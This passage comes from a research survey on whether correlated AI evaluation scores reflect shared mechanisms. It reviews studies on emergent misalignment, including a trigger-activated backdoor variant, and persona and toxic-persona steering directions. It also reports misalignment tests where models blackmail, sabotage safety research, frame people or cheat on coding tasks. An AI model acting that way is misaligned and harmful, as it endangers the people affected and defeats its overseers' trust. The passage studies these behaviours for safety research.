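Hunter and colleagues also subtracted the average effect of each method before the analysis. If every run had raised all the traits by the same amount, this subtraction would have removed the shared rise. Suppose each of 19 runs raises its own trait by 1 and the other 18 by 0.27. Every column then contains one 1 and eighteen copies of 0.27, and any two columns correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, even though every trait rose in every run. A general factor running from good to bad could remain after the subtraction,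 because some runs targeted good traits and others bad ones.

Rotation could still hide such a factor. Hunter and colleagues used varimax, which looks for axes on which each trait has either a large or a small loading. For example, suppose four traits form two pairs, with correlations of 0.73 within a pair and 0.48 across pairs. Before rotation, one factor loads at 0.78 on all four traits and explains about 60% of the variance, while a second explains about 12%. After varimax, two factors each explain 36.5%. Each loads at 0.8 on one pair and 0.3 on the other, so neither looks general. An unrotated analysis of the altered versions, together with a table of many different models' scores on the same 19 traits, would allow a fair comparison.

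In an appendix, Hunter and colleagues looked for the same groups of traits in activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They used an earlier set of traits and 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. For each copy, they averaged the shift in activations at one layer over 50 neutral prompts. The shifts pointed in broadly similar directions. All 276 pairs had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions.

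Much of this agreement came from a single direction, which accounted for about 52% of the length of each shift and seemed to reflect fine-tuning in general. If the rest of each shift were unrelated to the others, this direction alone would give a typical cosine of 0.52², or 0.27. After Hunter and colleagues removed it, the shifts for traits that were opposites in behaviour pointed no further apart than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). Of six behavioural factors in that earlier data, only empathy reappeared in the activations. For this model, how traits grouped in behaviour was a poor guide to how activations changed at that layer, at least on neutral prompts.

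### Health training that improved other behaviour

Training on one narrow subject can have broad effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models with equal compute. One received only ordinary reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of the data with conversations about health and rewarded beneficial behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty and avoiding unnecessary risk.

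The model with the health data did better on 17 of 19 alignment evaluations, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, as was one of the losses. Its score for not cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although nothing in the health conversations resembled those tasks on the surface. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

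In a related experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models on the same wider set of conversations from twelve subjects. They rewarded one for beneficial behaviour and the other for being helpful and following instructions. The first improved significantly on seven of ten evaluations and the second on none, so the improvement depended on the rewards and not on the conversations alone.

More frequent refusals explain only part of the improvement. The model trained on all twelve subjects refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only the cases in which neither model refused, the twelve-subject model still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations.

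One intervention improved many separate behaviours, which is good evidence for the change reading in a loose sense. It is weaker evidence that the behaviours all depend on one quantity, because the paper does not check whether the gains were proportional to the loadings. The model trained on all twelve subjects also gained 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 7.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The beneficial rewards may have taught it to work more carefully in general, which would help with both alignment and capability.

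Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, and the first component explained 28.2% of the variance, less than half the share in Petrova and Burden's table. They interpret that 28.2% as a sign of shared tendencies because it is more than chance would produce.

These results reverse the usual worry about the change reading, because the between-model correlations were weak but most evaluations improved together when the training of a single model changed. Both can be true if OpenAI's models differ in many ways that each affect one evaluation, while the beneficial rewards affect most of them. A weak component therefore doesn't show that behaviours will change independently under training.

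### Emergent misalignment and a model's earlier training

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in many areas unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training strengthens a harmful persona the network had already learned to represent.

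In one version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. Whether the behaviours moved together therefore depended on which prompts a researcher used.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found a similar spread after fine-tuning two models to give bad medical advice. One had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and the other had gone through it with the beneficial rewards. The table shows how much each score fell.

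| Evaluation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with beneficial rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the first model, the three scores unrelated to health fell about as much as the two health scores. In the second, the health scores fell almost as much as they had in the first, but the other three fell less than a third as much on average. So the same harmful training can have broad effects at one stage of a model's development and mostly narrow effects at another.

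The experiment can't show that the beneficial rewards made the difference because, as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, any long period of reinforcement learning might have protected the second model. In either case, later training can change which behaviours of a model move together, so a single measurement of them may not hold.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training can also affect which values a model picks up. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a description of how the model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if their documents had described different Model Specs.

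### When fixing one test leaves the rest unchanged

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared several ways of improving the same behaviour. The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of these, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

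The researchers then tried examples that looked quite different from the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice, so the assistant had no chance to do anything wrong itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as the 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

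This comes close to directly refuting the simple form of the change reading. Both kinds of training lowered the rate on the same test, but only one improved behaviour in other situations. A developer could not have predicted what happened to the other scores just from how much one score changed and how strongly it correlates with them across models. They would also have needed to know how the training changed that score.

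The quality of the explanations mattered. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to where it had started. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. In one comparison, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents were nothing like the test. They suspect that the effects of training spread further when it teaches reasons as well as actions, but they don't claim to know why these methods work.

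Such successes don't seem typical. Lindsey wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads interpretability research at the same company, so this judgement comes from someone who sees many attempts. Published studies may give a more favourable impression, because researchers are more likely to write at length about methods that generalise well.

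### From mathematics to other tasks

The evidence about capabilities is similarly mixed. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other areas. Training method was a better predictor of transfer than model size or architecture, and reinforcement learning led to more transfer than supervised fine-tuning.

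Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues trained copies of a single base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems using different methods. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but only those with the correct answer. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores in per cent, with the averages for other reasoning recalculated from the individual tests.

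| Tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (4 tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (4 tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved greatly in mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the first copy lost about 25 points and the second gained about 8. As with Claude's ethical dilemmas, similar gains on the trained task came with opposite changes on other tasks.

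Most of the apparent gain in other reasoning after imitation comes from ACPBench, a test of planning. The base model scored 10.7% on it, and every trained copy scored between 65% and 70%. Since very different kinds of training all produced about the same large jump, the base model may have failed to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, imitation raised the average by less than one point and reinforcement learning raised it by almost ten.

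ACPBench also distorts Huan and colleagues' transferability index, which is the average percentage gain on a group of tests divided by the average gain in mathematics. For a third copy, which imitated short solutions without extended reasoning, the index for other reasoning tests was 741.5%. This would mean that the model improved over seven times as much on those tests as in mathematics. Without ACPBench, the index would be about −25%, because the other three scores fell slightly on average.

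Some of the losses may also be exaggerated. After imitation, the score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises made-up information, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A score that close to zero could mean that the copy's answers no longer fitted the expected format, even if it still knew the facts. But accuracy in following instructions also fell, from 69.2% to 42.3%, so the damage was probably not limited to one scoring program.

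Even reinforcement learning raised scores unevenly, by 15.1 points on GPQA Diamond, 10.9 on a programming test, and only 0.8 on an instruction-following test. Tests closer to mathematics seem to have gained more, which fits overlapping elements better than a single ability. However, raw points are hard to compare between tests, and proportional gains could look uneven if the tests have different loadings or different spreads between models.

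The two copies differed in their training text as well as their training method, because the first learned from another model's writing and the second from its own. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's word probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why the first copy forgot more. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the Llama model took on the traits of whichever model had written its training text, which suggests that the source of the text matters too.

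### Checkpoints of a single training run

The copies of a model saved during one training run, called checkpoints, provide many more versions of it than most experiments do. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested 467 checkpoints from six pretraining runs on six benchmarks. They wanted to measure progress with fewer questions by choosing ones that suit the model's current level. They therefore studied how smoothly each benchmark's score changed over time, not how the benchmarks moved together, but their results still show what to expect from a table of checkpoint scores.

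Scores mostly follow the order of the checkpoints. With about 100 questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between a checkpoint's score and its place in the run was 0.85 by the method of Hofmann and colleagues. Two benchmarks that both rise this way and have nothing else in common will correlate at about 0.85², or 0.72. For six such benchmarks, the first component would account for 0.72 + 0.28/6, or about 77%, of the variance. This is as large as many of the components found between models.

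Comparing changes from one checkpoint to the next would remove this shared trend, but noise makes that difficult. With an older method of choosing the 100 questions, a score's total movement up and down was about 30 times its net change over the run. Hofmann and colleagues reduced this to about six times, but most of the movement still cancelled out. A researcher would therefore need many questions per checkpoint before concluding that two skills develop separately.

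A sudden change is easier to interpret than a gradual rise, because two behaviours that merely grew with training time would be unlikely to start together. In a 2025 experiment that Jagadeesh and colleagues describe, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in settings where cheating earned a reward. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. This timing suggests that learning to cheat changed something that the other behaviours also depended on, though it doesn't show what that was.

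## Whether a component matches a mechanism inside the network

When two behaviours change together, something inside the network may connect them. Researchers look for this connection by removing or strengthening one part of a trained model and recording which scores change. If a principal component matches a mechanism inside the network, these experiments should produce specific results, and a few recent studies come close to testing for them.

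### What the mechanism reading predicts

If a component corresponds to a part of each model, removing that part should lower scores on every test with a positive loading, and strengthening it should raise them. The changes, measured in standard deviations across models, should also be proportional to the loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proposed this condition, and here the treatment is the removal. Other models should have a counterpart of the part, and models with more of it should have higher component scores.

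Krakauer reports weights of 0.44 to 0.47 for four tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MATH, but only 0.20 for HumanEval. If the component matches a mechanism inside the network, an intervention on that mechanism that lowers MATH by one standard deviation should lower HumanEval by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. This prediction is harder to test on the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed. The benchmarks' loadings are all above 0.76, so the largest predicted drop is at most about a third bigger than the smallest. General damage that lowered all ten scores equally would produce almost the same pattern.

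To rule out general damage, researchers have to compare removing the chosen part with removing random parts of the same size. The random parts should come from the same layers and, ideally, have equally large activations. Otherwise the chosen part may do more damage only because its activations are unusually large.

### Removing the units behind one skill

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and recorded the activation of every unit (each number that one layer passes to the next). They selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words.

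Setting the top 0.125% of these units to zero lowered scores on three language benchmarks, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, that is 164 of 131,072 units. Zeroing the same number of random units had little effect (0.1). With the top 1% zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it finished the sentence correctly when random units were zeroed instead.

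AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words. Removing these units would therefore lower nearly every benchmark score, much as the mechanism reading predicts for a general ability. But a component reflects differences between models, and the language units work in all of these models, so they don't explain why some models score higher than others.

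The same method worked less well for other skills. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic. To find social units, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three of ten models seemed to have specialised reasoning units, and only four seemed to have specialised social units.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated this test on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They removed the most active 1% of units for each skill, the least active 1%, or one of 15 random sets. Removing the most active units did not lower scores significantly more than the other removals. On the MATH benchmark, removing the least active units lowered scores the most. On three social benchmarks, removing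 the arithmetic units lowered scores more than removing the social units.

These failures may occur partly because a unit can respond strongly to a task without contributing to the answer. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the units most responsive to a grammatical rule hurt performance much more than removing a random 1% of units. However, performance did not drop more for rules that activated the same units more consistently.

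Setting units to zero can also cause damage unrelated to their function, because it may produce activations that never occur in normal use. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment, and suggests that their language units may include some with unusually large activations. A random control set of equal size would contain few such units, so zeroing it could do less damage even if the language units had no special role in language.

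The way researchers select units can change which skills appear to have their own units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models by removing the neurons that mattered most for Chinese or for English. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing the English neurons did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. Ranking the neurons differently reversed this asymmetry.

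### Separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. The study used 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each question came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score was the difference between its activations on the two versions, multiplied by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron.

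For each task, Han and colleagues disabled the top 0.1% of neurons while the model did a different task. They replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, but by only 2.5 points when they didn't. Because disabling the same neurons barely affected other domains, general damage can't explain the larger drops.

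| Neurons removed | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All six models showed this pattern, so it meets the requirement for counterparts in other models better than most results do. But it is evidence for several separate mechanisms rather than one general ability. If the neurons that matter most for arithmetic also produced a general ability, removing them should have hurt social reasoning much more.

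The neurons that tasks shared also allow a rough comparison with Thomson's theory of overlapping elements. For each pair of tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This ratio averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains, so two tasks shared about 23% of their neurons in the first case and 6% in the second. If each neuron were one of Thomson's elements, test scores would correlate at about 0.23 within domains and 0.06 across them. Overlap among the most important neurons is far too small to produce the correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks, although less important neurons may overlap more.

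The method could have missed a general mechanism, because it gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, even if the model couldn't do either sum without it. A part that keeps track of the question or checks intermediate steps might behave the same way on both versions of a question. The neurons the method does find carry information specific to a question, and these are more likely to differ between domains. All of these experiments removed neurons or units, so they don't show whether strengthening one part would raise many scores.

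### Persona vectors and the toxic persona feature

Experiments on propensities usually alter a direction instead of a set of units. At each layer, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, h, and a direction v is another list of the same length. If v has length 1, researchers can strengthen or remove it as follows:

strengthened: h + αv

removed: h − (h · v)v

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, which researchers call steering. A negative α pushes the activations the opposite way.

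Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find such a direction from a short description of a trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses. For the trait "evil", the same model produces both groups, one with a system prompt to be evil and the other with a prompt to be kind. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly, which could explain emergent misalignment.

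A persona vector is evidence that one trait has a direction inside one model, but it doesn't show that dozens of traits share a single direction. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that even the vector for one trait, such as assertiveness, depends on the persona the prompt gives the model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, comes closer to testing for a shared cause. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and then the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask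 a model to play a role.

Steering GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned versions away from it suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues kept the intervention weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Among the fine-tuned models they examined, the rise in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest.

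But the ten features affected different behaviours. Steering towards the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full set of misbehaviours of any fine-tuned model. This suggests that fine-tuning can activate a few related mechanisms in different proportions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could also bring misaligned models' rates of misaligned answers almost back to their original levels. Different networks therefore seem to have features with similar effects, but this doesn't show that those features explain how the networks differ in ordinary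 use.

### Whether one direction underlies many misaligned behaviours

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from copies of a single model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped at 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an expected 0.0008 for random sets.

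Nadaf then trained the model on harmful advice while removing the persona directions from its activations. Without any removal, this training made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%, while removing the persona directions reduced it to zero. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without harmful training, raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

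Removing the directions after training eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so they seem more important for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards. But the claim that a component matches a mechanism is mainly about finished models. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice, so it may have blocked any kind of reckless character. The random directions were a weaker control because they matched the persona directions in number and layer but not in how much of the model's activity they carried.

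Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different kinds of harmful advice and ranked 368 heads in each. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies, whereas three random sets of five would share at least one head only about once in a thousand draws.

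They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Harmful advice in training | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The random replacements used the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, and each figure for them is an average over ten sets. The result is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to misalignment, although the test used only nine prompts. It is weaker evidence that the three copies came to rely on the same heads independently, because Haseeb and Tahir ranked the heads using example answers that all came from the copy with medical training. The copies also began as the same network,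 so we can infer little from a shared head about models that different developers trained from scratch.

Li, Dai and colleagues found that even copies of one model can have different misalignment directions. In an Olmo model, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice produced similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.77, but training on insecure code produced a direction unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Format accounted for some of the difference. When they rewrote the medical advice as code and trained a Qwen model on the original and another on the rewrite, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.46.

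They then tried using one copy's direction to correct another. Removing the medical copy's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. They did not compare this with removing a random direction, so some of the increase could be general damage. Still, if both copies misbehaved because of the same direction, removing either copy's direction should have lowered misalignment.

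Nadaf took directions from an unaltered model given instructions on how to behave, whereas Li and colleagues took theirs from models after harmful training, so the two kinds of direction may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled their training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between harmfulness and distance from that data. For models with an evil system prompt, the correlation was only −0.08. A model may have a general representation of a bad character that some kinds of training activate and others mostly bypass.

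### Equal scores with different mechanisms

A component is also an unreliable guide to mechanisms because two networks can get the same scores in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. The networks learned to place numbers around a circle, but similar networks used two different algorithms to add them.

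In the Clock algorithm, the network adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 420 degrees. The method fails on a single circle for opposite numbers such as 8 and 2, because their average is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the network has to combine several circles.

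The Clock and Pizza algorithms can both produce correct sums, so accuracy alone isn't enough to identify which one a network uses. Which one a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention, and many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. Removing the part that adds the two angles would disable a Clock network, but a Pizza network might not have that part, because it averages points instead.

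Whether the two networks have different mechanisms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that both follow the same procedure at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves a single number. Someone looking for a mechanism's counterpart in other models therefore has to decide in advance how similar the two must be, or almost any two successful networks could count as a match.

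Language models can also have equal scores and different internals. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. This model and an unaltered one would have the same value in a score matrix, even though further bad training data would raise the score. Equal scores above zero can be just as misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

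### An experiment on a published component

No published study appears to have tested the loadings of a cross-model component by altering those models' internals. Han and colleagues removed neurons but did not compare the resulting drops in performance with loadings. Hunter and colleagues compared behavioural factors with activations, but those factors came from altered versions of individual models.

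Petrova and Burden's alignment component would be a good one to test because its loadings vary widely. They are 0.872 for harmful system prompts, 0.663 for harmful content and −0.113 for self-preservation. If the component matches a mechanism inside the network, an intervention on that mechanism that lowers the first score by one standard deviation should lower the second by 0.76 standard deviations and raise the third by 0.13.

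Researchers could take several open-weight models from different developers. In each model, they would look for a direction that separates good from bad answers on half of the 37 behaviours and test it on the other half, because using the same behaviours for both steps would almost guarantee some agreement. They would then remove and strengthen the direction in small steps, measure all the behaviours after each step, and express the changes in standard deviations across Petrova and Burden's 24 models.

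Researchers would compare the chosen direction with many random directions from the same layers, adjusting the strength of each random direction until it lowered the average score by the same amount. Only the pattern of changes could then differ. If the component matches a mechanism inside the network, the changes from the chosen direction should follow the loadings much more closely than those from the random ones. The experiment should also include capability tests, because the alignment component overlaps with capability and a direction that lowered mathematics scores as well might represent general competence.

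A direction that passed these tests in every model might still not explain the component. Its activity in the unaltered models would also have to predict which of them behave better. Otherwise, it could be something that all the behaviours depend on but that doesn't explain the differences between models. A failed test would be harder to interpret, because the mechanism might involve many directions at once or lie in layers the researchers did not examine. But if each behaviour had its own direction, and removing one left the other behaviours unchanged, the component would not match a shared mechanism in those models.

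## Measuring one model without comparing it to others

A model's component score depends on which other models are in the table. Researchers can avoid this by recording how a single model's success changes as questions get harder, or how its choices change with the situation. They then analyse variation between questions or situations rather than between models.

### Rating what each question demands

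ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") measures one model's capabilities without comparing it to other models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, following their 2025 preprint.

They wrote a rubric for each of 18 kinds of demand a question can make, with levels from 0 to "5 or above" and three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

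For example, a model might read a story in which someone moves a marble while Sally is away, and then be asked where she will look for it. This question may be at level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The levels are defined relative to people, not other models. A group of 1,000 people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level 3 question, and each further level multiplies the size of the group by ten.

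OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and 15 models then answered the questions.

### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by how much of that ability they demand. They leave out any question that demands more of another ability, so that a lack of knowledge, for example, is less likely to look like poor reasoning. Then they plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises.

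A model's ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty, which is almost the same number if the curve starts near 100%. Based on 3,785 questions, they found that Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The model should correctly answer about half of the questions at that level and more than half of the easier ones.

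In this invented example with only two demands, a model answers 100 questions at each level of each demand. The table shows how many it gets right.

| Level | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 95 |
| 2 | 73 | 88 |
| 3 | 50 | 73 |
| 4 | 27 | 50 |
| 5 | 12 | 27 |

The model's ability is 3 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge. Its average score on the reasoning questions is 50%. Adding 900 reasoning questions at level 5 would lower that average to about 26%, but it wouldn't change the model's success rate at each level or its reasoning ability.

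The abilities can also predict success on a new question. For an ability a and a demand d, the simplest formula gives the chance of meeting that demand as

p = σ(a − d)

where σ is the logistic function. A question with demands of 1 for reasoning and 2 for knowledge gives 0.88 in both cases. One with demands of 2 and 5 gives 0.73 for reasoning and 0.27 for knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of combining such chances, including the geometric mean. For the second question, the geometric mean is √(0.73 × 0.27), or about 44%, while an ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean is lower because it gives more weight to the ability that the model lacks. The full formula combines all 18 demands and the chance of guessing correctly.

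### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it gets wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. The formula with the geometric mean averaged 0.74 over the 15 models, with stronger models weighted more heavily.

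A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each model, using the 19 ratings of each question and that model's results. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings. One was a random forest based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

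| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did as well as the fine-tuned model, and their predicted probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, with a typical error of about 1 percentage point compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. When the researchers left out entire benchmarks, the ratings' score fell to 0.75, and the text-based predictors' scores fell much more.

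These results are good evidence that the ratings carry over to new questions, but weaker evidence that models have 18 separate abilities. The random forest scored 0.742 on new benchmarks with only six of the 19 ratings, almost the same as with all of them. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a single rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Predictions from that rating alone scored 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new benchmarks. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing roughly how hard a question is, similar to how a single component can predict many benchmark scores.

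### The raters, the questions and the list of abilities

ADeLe relies on a language model to apply the rubrics correctly. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs well, averaging 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. Ratings from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters matched the human ratings less closely and gave somewhat worse predictions.

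GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. They were still the easiest to predict when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, so the main reason is unlikely to be that GPT-4o rated questions as hard when it could not answer them.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem for interpreting a profile. Some demands nearly always rise together in the battery. For example, questions that require forming new concepts usually also require logical reasoning, and the two ratings correlate at more than 0.8. Excluding questions where another demand is higher doesn't separate two demands at the same level. A model that fails such questions because it reasons poorly may therefore also get a low ability score for forming concepts.

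The battery also has too few hard questions for strong models. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the best models still did well at level 5. Their estimated abilities on several demands are above 5, where there is no data, so the estimates depend on how the curve is extended. Zhou and colleagues assume that success reaches zero at level 20, and they give that assumption as much weight as all the actual results combined. Newer models are much stronger than o1, so measuring them would require harder questions.

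The ADeLe Team, in a note recommending the method, argues that the initial list of abilities matters little as long as researchers check which ones predict success. Researchers can use such checks to remove useless abilities from the list, but not to find ones that nobody thought to include. If the list has 18 abilities, the profile will also have 18 numbers, whether the model has only a few separate abilities or hundreds.

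### What happens when another model joins

Adding a model can change other models' component scores. It can also shift their positions on a common scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the method estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together.

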